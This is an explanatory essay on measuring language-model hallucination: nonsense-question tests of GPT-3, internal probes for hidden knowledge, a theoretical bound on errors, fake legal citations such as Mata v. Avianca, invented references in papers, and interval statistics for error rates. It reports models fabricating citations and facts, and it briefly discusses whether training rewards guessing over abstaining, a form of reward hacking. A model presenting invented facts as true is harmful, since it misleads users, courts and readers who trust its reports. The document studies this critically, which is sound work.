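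The dispute resumed in 2022 after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published similar nonsense questions in *The Economist*. A user called rictic replied that GPT-3 could often spot them if the prompt let it reply "yo be real". Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. So he let it answer, say "I don't know" if the question made sense, or say "yo be real" if it didn't.

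Davis listed every question he ran with this prompt. GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is a meaningful question. It replied that it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco. It gave a real answer to only seven questions and got five right. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but it gave the same answer for 7 April. From this very small sample, Davis concluded that GPT-3 was probably better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart, but not reliable.

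The list is complete, so readers can dispute Davis's choice of questions but don't have to wonder whether he discarded any answers. Davis also reran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt, which doesn't mention "I don't know". GPT-3 then gave wrong answers to the questions it had previously said it couldn't answer. He summarises those results but doesn't list them.

### Bad prompts and lucky answers

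Gwern is right that a failure on one prompt doesn't prove ignorance. But if every failure is blamed on a bad prompt, no failure can count against a model. A tester can make the claim that a model lacks a fact testable by limiting the search. For example, they could write 20 prompts about Cho's employer in advance, sample 100 answers to each, and publish all of them. If none of the 2,000 answers is right, then by the rule of three the model gives the right answer less than about 0.15% of the time on average across those prompts. Someone who still thinks the model knows the fact can propose another prompt, but has to show that it works.

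A better prompt can also make the task easier. A commenter on rictic's post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, points out that nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so GPT-3 should give any question a low starting probability of being nonsense, perhaps 1 in 10,000. The commenter suggests that this rises to about 1 in 3 if the prompt announces that some questions will be nonsense. To become 80% sure, GPT-3 then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1, compared with about 40,000 to 1 without the announcement. An odd combination of words might supply the weaker evidence without any grasp of the subject, so success with "yo be real" doesn't fully answer Hofstadter. Both sides can be right, because GPT-3 could detect much of the nonsense when warned but usually didn't otherwise.

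Right answers also need to be checked for luck. If a model guesses birthdays at random, the chance that at least one of 365 guesses is right is 1 − (364/365)^365, or 63%. A screenshot of that right guess would not prove that the model knew the date, although it would count as proof under a literal reading of Gwern's slogan. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, because random guessing gets half of them right on average.

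How often a model gives the right answer is better evidence of knowledge than whether it ever does. In 365 tries, a random guesser would name the right birthday about once, and the chance of naming it ten or more times is about one in ten million. But models don't guess uniformly, and a model that often answers "1 January" will seem to know the birthday of everyone born on that day. A tester can check for this by asking the model about other people and counting how often it gives the same date.

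Resampling can sometimes separate the part of an answer that a model has stored from the part it makes up. In the 2022 discussion, someone asked GPT-3 for the great-grandparents of Warren Harding, the American president, got "Yo be real", and concluded that GPT-3 treats anything outside its knowledge as nonsense. Another commenter asked the question several times and got "Amos and Abigail Harding", "Amos and Arvilla Harding", "yo be real" again, and the names of Harding's parents. Harding had a great-great-grandfather named Amos. GPT-3 seems to have stored only a rough association between Amos and Harding's ancestors and filled in the rest with old-fashioned names.

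### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Gwern's argument leaves open what would count as knowledge that no prompt has yet brought out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a definition that doesn't depend on any single answer. Take a question and collect plausible answers to it, some correct and some not. Form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and give each answer a score computed from the model. Then:

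knowledge of the fact = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A knowledge score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. The result depends on how the answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as its probability of generating the answer, or of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method may also use the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from those numbers whether an answer is correct. If the internal method ranks answers better than any external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

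Researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, because such facts are hard to guess and have one clear answer. The models worked without retrieval and gave 1,000 sampled answers per question. Another language model compared each answer with the correct one.

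One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and in 1,000 samples it never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses". When the six candidate answers were compared in pairs, the correct answer had the higher probability in only three of eight pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. A critic who sampled Gemma's answer a few times would have reported, accurately, that it confuses a bus with an engine, but would have been wrong to conclude that nothing in Gemma connects the B58 with Volvo's bus division.

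The internal score beat the external ones for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

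A thousand failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks a fact, but they are useful evidence that it does. The probe identified the right answer for roughly one in six to one in eight of the questions on which sampling produced nothing correct. For the rest, the probe didn't find full knowledge either, so the fact may be missing from the model's weights, or the probe may be too crude to find it.

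It is debatable whether picking the right answer from a list counts as knowing it. People can often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and we usually credit them with some knowledge, but a chatbot's user gets only what it generates. The researchers also trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, though they excluded the tested facts. Internal states may also be a poor guide to truth. Gekhman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question, but they tested only small models.

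Their results also illustrate the problem of luck. At least one of the 1,000 answers was right for 44% of the questions, but the models' default answer was right for only 21%. When the probe chose among the 1,000, accuracy rose to just 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers the probe did not choose were guesses. Searching the samples for correct answers and publishing only those would have made the models look about twice as knowledgeable as their default answers did.

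### When one case stands for a class

One fabricated answer can be reason to suspect that a model will fabricate others if a known mechanism produced it and the same mechanism applies to other questions. Kalai and colleagues propose such a mechanism for facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn.

If you remove one statement of a person's birthday at random from a training text, the rest of the text will lack that birthday if it was stated only once. The share of birthday statements that occur exactly once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday the text never mentions. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. For such a person, a model can only abstain or guess, and a guess is right one time in 365. Pretraining leads a model to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, so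 it will often guess.

In their idealised setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate and δ is the measure of miscalibration from the general bound. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, so a well-calibrated model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The bound is close to the best possible, because a learner can be constructed whose error rate is at most about s. That learner can remember the facts it saw once, and its errors are about people it never saw. The singletons only indicate how many such people there are, so the theorem does not imply that models get wrong the facts they saw once.

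This lets the birthday example support a broader conclusion than three wrong dates could on their own. The theorem makes no assumption about the model's architecture, and it predicts where errors should be rare as well as where they should be common. Almost every country's capital appears many times in training text, so s is near zero and the theorem doesn't require any errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong.

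*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this framework, by Kalai and Vempala, defines hallucination without a separate notion of truth. A fact is whatever the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The later version lets the researcher decide which statements are errors, but it assumes that the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination if the text does contain errors.

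The theorem is also about base models, which have only been pretrained, while the DeepSeek-V3 that made up birthdays for Kalai was a chatbot that had been trained further. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. To explain why chatbots still hallucinate, they argue that the usual tests reward guessing. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies develop models, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

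*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes but don't separate them by experiment. The causes are that the model can't retrieve the fact and that training rewards it for not abstaining. The study proposes to separate them by comparing requests about obscure but real things with requests that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to supply the facts in both cases, but an honest answer would differ between them.

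Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument about incentives. They hold that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, only continues patterns of text and cannot detect internally when it lacks the facts. In their view, rewarding abstention would only teach it another pattern, that of producing "I don't know" in certain contexts. They cite their own experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

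If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, one fabricated answer from a transformer would be evidence about all transformers. But the oracle shows only that an external check is sufficient to stop false answers, not that it is necessary. Kalai and colleagues would agree that it is sufficient, since their example of a system that never hallucinates has a database. The claim that models have no internal signal also fits poorly with the evidence above. Gekhman's probe found information about correct answers inside three transformers, and the consistency check greatly reduced wrong answers without any outside facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that these signals are statistical and don't amount to knowledge of the world, but a model can still use a statistical signal to decide when to abstain if the signal is accurate enough.

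*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more general proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. This supports "all models share the fault" in a literal sense, but it doesn't show how often models err or on which questions. "I don't know" also fails to match the ground truth, so the proof is compatible with a model that never states a falsehood. The same overview mentions another possible cause: people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. That could explain why a chatbot endorses a user's mistake, but not why GPT-3 attributed a career in Go to Cho.

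It is unclear whether the Cho biography belongs to the class the theorem covers. Kalai and colleagues fit biographies into their framework by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error. This makes errors likely even for a fairly knowledgeable model. If a biography contains ten details, each independently right 90% of the time, only 35% of biographies will be free of error. But the singleton rate doesn't obviously explain an error about a well-known researcher's employer, because that fact, like Thierry Henry's birth year, probably appears many times in training text.

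Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with invented references. Publications usually appear in many places, such as researchers' web pages and other papers' bibliographies, so few should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is a different mechanism with a different class of expected errors, and the bound does not indicate how large that class is. To generalise from Cho's biography, someone would first have to find out which of its false details concern facts that appeared often in GPT-3's training text and which concern facts that rarely appeared there.

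## Collections of real cases, and the missing denominator

GPT-3's invented biography of Kyunghyun Cho shows that the model can fabricate, but not how often it does. A collection of thousands of fabrications wouldn't show the rate either without a count of all the outputs it was drawn from. Courts supply a collection of that size, because a cited decision either exists or doesn't, and judges who find a fake one often write about it.

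*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-known example. According to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the decisions, Mata's lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The docket entry, S.D.N.Y.'s *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), shows that he also made them write to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. ChatGPT could not yet search the web when the lawyers wrote the brief, so these fabrications came from a model without retrieval.

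### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue and, if so, "to what extent" (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, but Charlotin uses his discretion to include some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Each decision counts once, however many fabrications it involves. The entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. In another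 early entry, an electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer after he filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT, which may not be a hallucination in the sense of a falsehood presented as fact.

The database had 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models. It had 1,455 a year later and 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

A reader who wanted to use these cases as evidence about models without retrieval would need to know which tool each party used and whether it could search. The database has a column for the tool but none for search. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the tools in the 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, as of 12 October 2026. The column read "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in 145, and it named a tool in only 117. About 57 entries named ChatGPT or a GPT model, but that doesn't establish whether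 the tool could search, because later versions of ChatGPT can search the web.

Roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw or CoCounsel. Such products usually retrieve documents, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval. In a recent English case, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. It came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. Apart from early cases like *Mata*, then, the database is mostly evidence about AI tools in general.

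### Four quantities behind one count

The number of cases in a collection is a product:

reported cases = uses × error rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Here a use is a court filing drafted with AI, and the error rate is the share of those filings that contain an invented citation. The rate is lower for filings than for AI drafts because some people check before they file. An error is detected when a judge or an opponent notices the invented citation, and reported when the court writes about it and someone adds the decision to the collection.

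The table uses made-up numbers and merges the last two factors into one.

| Scenario | AI-assisted filings | Error rate | Chance of being caught and reported | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| B | 10 million | 0.02% | 50% | 1,000 |
| A, a year later | 4 million | 0.5% | 20% | 4,000 |

Scenarios A and B produce the same count, although the error rate is 50 times higher in A. A longer list would not help distinguish them, because ten times as many filings would give 10,000 cases in both. A large collection gives a fairly good estimate of the product of the four quantities, but not of each quantity separately.

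The number of reported cases sets a minimum for the error rate. There must be at least as many actual cases as reported ones, so the error rate is at least the number of reported cases divided by the number of uses. If people had filed ten million AI-assisted documents, the 2,334 cases would imply an error rate of at least 0.023%. Calculating a maximum would also require a minimum for the chance that an invention gets caught and reported.

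In the table's last row, the error rate has halved and the count has quadrupled. Something similar may have happened with real cases. By Vaquill AI's count, American entries involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Suppose that lawyers filed five times as many AI-assisted documents in 2025, and that each invention was six times as likely to enter the database. At a constant error rate, the count would have risen thirtyfold, so a fifteenfold rise would mean the error rate had halved.

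The five and the six are guesses, but both quantities probably did grow. Charlotin only began collecting in 2025, and judges had heard of *Mata* by then. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes 2025 as "an explosion of hallucination incidents". That is fair as a description of the recorded incidents, but the models may have been improving at the same time.

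The count has since started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He may be right, but a falling count measures the error rate no better than a rising one. The count could also be falling because lawyers are checking more or because judges have tired of writing about fake citations.

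Decisions also reach the database late. By Robert's figures, about 1,400 cases date from before April 2026. If the 435 cases from the second quarter were spread evenly, the database should have held about 1,620 by 17 May, but it held 1,455. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as late entries arrive.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured the models directly. They asked eight successive ChatGPT models, each at some time the default for free users, to draft the same 92 legal documents. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different citation. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, while filings with fake citations became more common. The hallucination rate later rose to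 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

These results contradict the idea that each new model fabricates fewer citations than the last. They don't refute Charlotin's explanation for 2026, because the test ended with GPT-5.1 and much stronger models have come out since. The prompts also asked for documents like those that had got people into trouble, so the rates may be higher than in legal drafting generally.

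### Questions about a random sample of court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, set out to replace what they call "impressionistic accounts", such as news stories about *Mata*, with hallucination rates. They randomly sampled 5,000 published decisions each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They balanced the samples across years and, for the lower courts, across regions.

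They wrote 14 kinds of question about these cases, ranging from whether a case is real to what its central holding is. Four models answered the questions without retrieval: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. For nine of the questions, they compared the answers with existing records. The other five had no answer key, so they asked about 100 cases per level, posed each question twice with sampling on, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions between the two answers. At least one of two contradictory answers must be false, but this method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the hallucination rates for these questions are lower bounds.

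On the questions with an answer key, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. These figures are averages over a very wide range of rates.

| Question | Court | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | Supreme Court | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Which court decided the case? | District courts | 83% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
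| What is its citation? | District courts | 27% | 94% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | Supreme Court | 80% | 83% | 86% | 88% |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | Supreme Court | 83% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| What is its central holding? (lower bound) | Supreme Court | 60% | 73% | 78% | 92% |

The first question is easy because the prompt includes the citation, and the Supreme Court has its own series of law reports. The decisions of the 94 district courts share a series.

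Except for the central holding, these rates come from prompts with three worked examples. Dahl and colleagues found little difference overall when they left the examples out, but when they asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from a district court decision, its hallucination rate was 0% without examples and 100% with them. They don't count an abstention as a hallucination, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 abstained unless the prompt included examples of how to answer.

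The denominator in this sample is a set of questions about randomly chosen cases, but lawyers mostly cite well-known ones. Three of the four models had much lower error rates on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. Lawyers also tend to ask a model to suggest cases, which lets it pick ones whose citations it learned well in training. GPT-3.5 got 94% of district court citations wrong when Dahl and colleagues chose the cases, but it hallucinated only about 25% of its citations when Liu and colleagues let it choose, and it chose mostly landmark cases.

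Other differences raise the rate per filing. A brief contains many citations, and one invented citation is enough to make it defective, though the filer may catch it before filing. Nobody can convert the 58% rate for answers into a rate for court filings without knowing how much each of these differences matters.

### Searching millions of references

Researchers can count invented references in scientific papers whether or not anyone has complained about them, because reference lists are public and can be checked against large indexes. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

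They searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work, used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, and looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of a formatting fault or a gap in the index. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so Zhao and colleagues took it as a baseline:

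estimated share of hallucinated references = share without a match now − share without a match before ChatGPT

In August 2025 the estimate was 0.39% for arXiv, 0.21% for bioRxiv, 1.91% for SSRN and 0.27% for PubMed Central. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

These are rates per reference in the literature, including references in papers that nobody used AI to write. They are far below the rates for the models themselves, which hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated in experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite. The rates in the literature are lower because some authors didn't ask a model for references and others checked the ones they got. Retrieval may also have affected these rates. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and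 colleagues suggest that AI search tools may explain the delay.

They also estimated something close to the chance that an invented reference is detected, a figure we lack for court filings. About 79% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past the server's moderators. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of the non-existent references were still there when a journal published the paper. If most invented references get past moderators, editors and reviewers, a list of the ones that caused a scandal will leave out most of them.

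Even with a denominator, the number of fabricated references found depends heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' study with one by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which also covered about 2.5 million papers, all biomedical. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in total, while Zhao and colleagues put the number in PubMed Central at 8,140 for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* count may be lower partly because the study verified only references with a standard identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million, and a fabricated reference may well lack one.

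The two studies agree on the trend. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. These are rates per paper, so growth in the number of papers can't explain the rise. It could still come from more authors using AI, with no change in the models' error rate.

Smaller audits can check references by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. One of the 30 references had a real title and venue, but every author was wrong. Zhao and colleagues would have missed it because they checked only titles. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) draws on an AI detection company's scan of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference on machine learning. The company found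 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of the total. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe searched every paper from three conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one hallucinated reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

### What doctors learn from single reports

Medicine has had the same problem for longer. According to *The impact of oral and systemic medications on the eye*, 153 countries have a national centre where health workers can report suspected harm from a drug. Reporting is mostly voluntary, so the number of reports about a drug depends on how many people take it and how alert their doctors are, as well as on how dangerous it is.

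Calculating a rate of drug reactions requires monitoring every patient. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* did this at an Ethiopian hospital and recorded suspected reactions in 52 patients, 14.7% of the total. The study had a denominator, but the researchers often couldn't tell whether the drug had caused the reaction. On a standard questionnaire, they rated 33 of the reactions as "possible" and 18 as "doubtful". Only four reactions returned when the patient took the drug again, which is much stronger evidence than timing alone.

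*Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes a similar scale from the WHO's centre for drug monitoring. When the timing fits, a reaction is "possible" if something else could explain it and "probable" if nothing else does.

Some single reports can show that a drug harmed a patient without needing a comparison group. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes several kinds. Doctors may find a deposit of the drug in the patient's tissue, or an injury whose place or pattern only the drug can explain. A physical or chemical test may prove the damage, or the patient may have an infection that came from the product.

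An invented citation is definitive in this way about the case not existing, since anyone with access to the law reports can check. It is less definitive about the cause. Liu and colleagues point to an American decision from 2009 that discusses a made-up citation, too early for a chatbot to have been responsible. In *Mata* the lawyers admitted using ChatGPT. In a Western Australian case from the same year, which Charlotin lists as "Implied", the judges wrote only that a man representing himself might have had help, "perhaps" from an AI program. On the WHO scale, that would make the link to AI possible rather than probable. Zhao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by subtracting the failures that occurred before ChatGPT, which rules out other causes for the literature as a whole but not for any particular reference.

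### What a collection of cases can establish

Charlotin's database shows that invented citations do harm in real court cases. Courts have fined lawyers and dismissed claims over them, and opponents and judges have spent time looking for decisions that don't exist. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish this, even without a rate.

The cases are also a good guide to the forms that errors take. Liu and colleagues used court records to draw up a list of five:

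- The cited case does not exist.
- The name and the citation belong to different cases.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation does not appear in the decision.
- The decision is real but doesn't support the point.

They then planted errors of each kind in real briefs to test whether AI could catch them. A small random sample of citations could easily have missed the rarer kinds.

In the court records, 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted concerned people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn, who read the court orders behind a sample of entries for Stanford CIS, reached a similar conclusion about who files the material. In a passage that Willison quotes, she calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by free or cheap tools when they can't afford a lawyer. Her point about harm doesn't need a denominator. But the figures don't show that people without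 lawyers are more likely to file an invented citation each time they use AI, because nobody knows how many of them use it.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Charlotin's coverage of the United States is especially good because US court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

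Finally, a collection gives a minimum count, here 2,334 minus the entries in which nobody confirmed that AI was the cause. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Whether he is right depends on how many filings people have drafted with AI and how many inventions the courts have missed.

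## Measuring the error rate in conversation

Researchers who run a chatbot themselves know how many responses it gave and can check every one, so they can calculate an error rate, which collections of court cases don't allow. The rate still depends on how they choose the conversations, what they count and who does the labelling. In 2021, for example, two studies tested BART-Large without retrieval. Shuster and colleagues measured an error rate of 68.2%, while Komeili and colleagues found that 7.1% of its responses were factually incorrect. Both teams belonged to Facebook AI Research, and Kurt Shuster and Jason Weston worked on both studies.

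### Conversations and responses

To measure the error rate, Shuster and colleagues had BART-Large write the next reply in conversations that people had already held, taken from the Wizard of Wikipedia collection. They labelled 100 replies, all from a part of the collection whose 58 topics don't appear in the training conversations. Because people had written the earlier messages, BART-Large was never responding to its own mistakes.

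Komeili and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the model live. Each crowdworker played a character with a particular interest, such as a tennis fan whose favourite player is Rafael Nadal. Each conversation had 15 messages, eight from the model, and nearly 100 conversations produced 764 labelled responses. In a live chat the model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, so one error can lead to another.

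Live chats are closer to ordinary use than fixed conversations, but they make it harder to compare two models because each model receives different messages. For example, a person who gets a dull answer about tennis may change the subject. In fixed conversations, both models reply to the same messages, so a difference in their error rates can't come from one getting easier questions.

Researchers then generate the responses, and their choice of settings matters too. Komeili's team barred replies shorter than 20 tokens, as Roller and colleagues had done with BlenderBot. Shuster's team tried various settings and kept those that produced the greatest word overlap with human replies.

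The name "BART-Large" also covers two different models. Shuster's team fine-tuned theirs on Wizard of Wikipedia, while Komeili's team tested a version fine-tuned on Wizard of the Internet. Komeili's team used the same Wizard of Wikipedia conversations to compare models trained in these two ways, measuring how much each model's words overlapped with the passage a human had used for the reply. The model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia scored 17.7 out of 100, and the other scored 13.1. The Wikipedia training probably made the model state more encyclopedic facts, each of which could be wrong.

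### Units and abstentions

If a response makes five claims and one is false, the error rate is 20% per claim but 100% per response. Both BART-Large studies reported the rate per response.

If errors occurred independently, at a rate of 7.1% per response, a conversation with eight responses would have a 45% chance of containing at least one error (1 − (1 − 0.071)^8). Errors in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent, because some topics are harder than others and a model may repeat itself. Komeili's 7.1% corresponds to about 54 incorrect responses in some 96 conversations. That is consistent with anywhere from about 7% of conversations containing an error, if the errors were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to 57%, if no conversation had more than one.

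Abstentions raise a similar problem. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models invent software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers install. It reports rates per package mentioned and per generation, meaning per answer to a programming request. A refusal mentions no packages, so it lowers the rate per generation but doesn't affect the rate per mention. Refusals, which here include answers without usable code, made up 1.27% of generations for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting.

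Suppose one model refuses 1% of coding requests and another refuses 32%, and each invents a package in 10% of the answers that do contain code. Their rates per generation would be 9.9% and 6.8%, although their code is equally unreliable. A company should use the rate per generation to estimate how many invented packages its programmers will encounter. A programmer wondering whether a particular package exists needs the rate per mention. Publishing the refusal rate as well lets readers see how much of a low error rate comes from refusing.

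### Labelling

Shuster and colleagues used researchers from their own lab as annotators. For each model response, the annotators saw the conversation, the reply a human had written at that point, and the passage the human had based it on. They answered the question, "Is **some** of the model output factually incorrect? An admixture of ideas?" One false detail was therefore enough to count a response as a hallucination.

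After each message from the chatbot, Komeili's crowdworkers ticked any boxes that applied to it, including one for factual incorrectness, and then wrote their next line in character. If they left that box empty, the response counted as free of factual error. A crowdworker who didn't know when Thierry Henry was born, and didn't look it up, would have recorded the 1931 reply as correct.

The rate that annotators report depends on two kinds of mistake:

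measured rate = true rate × share of errors noticed + (1 − true rate) × share of correct responses wrongly flagged

If BART-Large made errors in 68.2% of its responses to the crowdworkers, and the 7.1% they flagged were all errors, then they noticed about one error in ten. That would be poor even for people who were also playing a character, such as a tennis fan, so missed errors may well explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

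Users report few errors when they aren't asked to label every message. On the public website for BlenderBot 3, users could give a message a thumbs down and choose a reason. According to the BlenderBot 3 paper by Shuster and colleagues, they marked 1.1% of 9,197 messages from the largest version as "Nonsensical / Incorrect". Crowdworkers who had to label every message from that version judged 2.1% factually incorrect, not counting nonsense. The conversations were different, but many users probably noticed errors and didn't report them.

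Annotators can also flag too many responses as hallucinated. Shuster's annotators were colleagues of the people who had built the retrieval systems. They saw a retrieved document beside each response from those systems, so a missing document would have revealed that the response came from BART-Large without retrieval. There is no evidence that this influenced them, but a safer design would have hidden which system wrote each response.

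Annotators in Shuster and colleagues' study could mark a response as "unclear" if it was impossible to judge. This may explain why the result was 68.2%, which no whole number of responses out of 100 can give. Sixty out of 88 does, for example, so the researchers may have left out 12 unclear responses, though having several people label some of the responses could also produce such a figure. If there were 60 errors and 12 unclear responses, the error rate would be 60% with the unclear ones counted as correct and 72% with them counted as errors. Publishing the numbers of correct, incorrect and unclear responses would let readers calculate the rate either way.

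### An interval that allows for clustering

A rate from a sample needs an interval around it, because another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. For n independent responses and a measured rate r, the usual 95% interval is:

r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

This gives about 59% to 77% for Shuster's 100 responses and 5.3% to 8.9% for Komeili's 764. Chance in which responses were picked can't explain a gap this large.

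The interval for Komeili's result is probably too narrow, because eight responses from one conversation aren't eight independent pieces of evidence. Once a chat has turned to a subject about which the model knows little, several replies in a row may be wrong. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. They allow for clusters by calculating how far the number of errors in each conversation lies from the number expected at the overall rate:

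standard error = √(sum over conversations of (e − r × m)²) / N

Here m is the number of responses in a conversation, e is how many of them are false, and N is the total number of responses. The 95% interval is r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose 100 conversations have eight responses each and 56 of the 800 responses are false, a rate of 7%. The formula for independent responses gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. If the errors fall in 56 different conversations, the clustered formula gives a margin of 1.2 points. If they fall in seven conversations, with eight errors in each, it gives 5.0 points, and the interval runs from 2% to 12%.

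The same calculation works when a researcher asks a model one question many times, with the question as the cluster. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing tests of language models, attributes the method for such tests to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. With eight equally long turns per conversation, the factor can't exceed √8, or about 2.8, but it can be larger in longer conversations.

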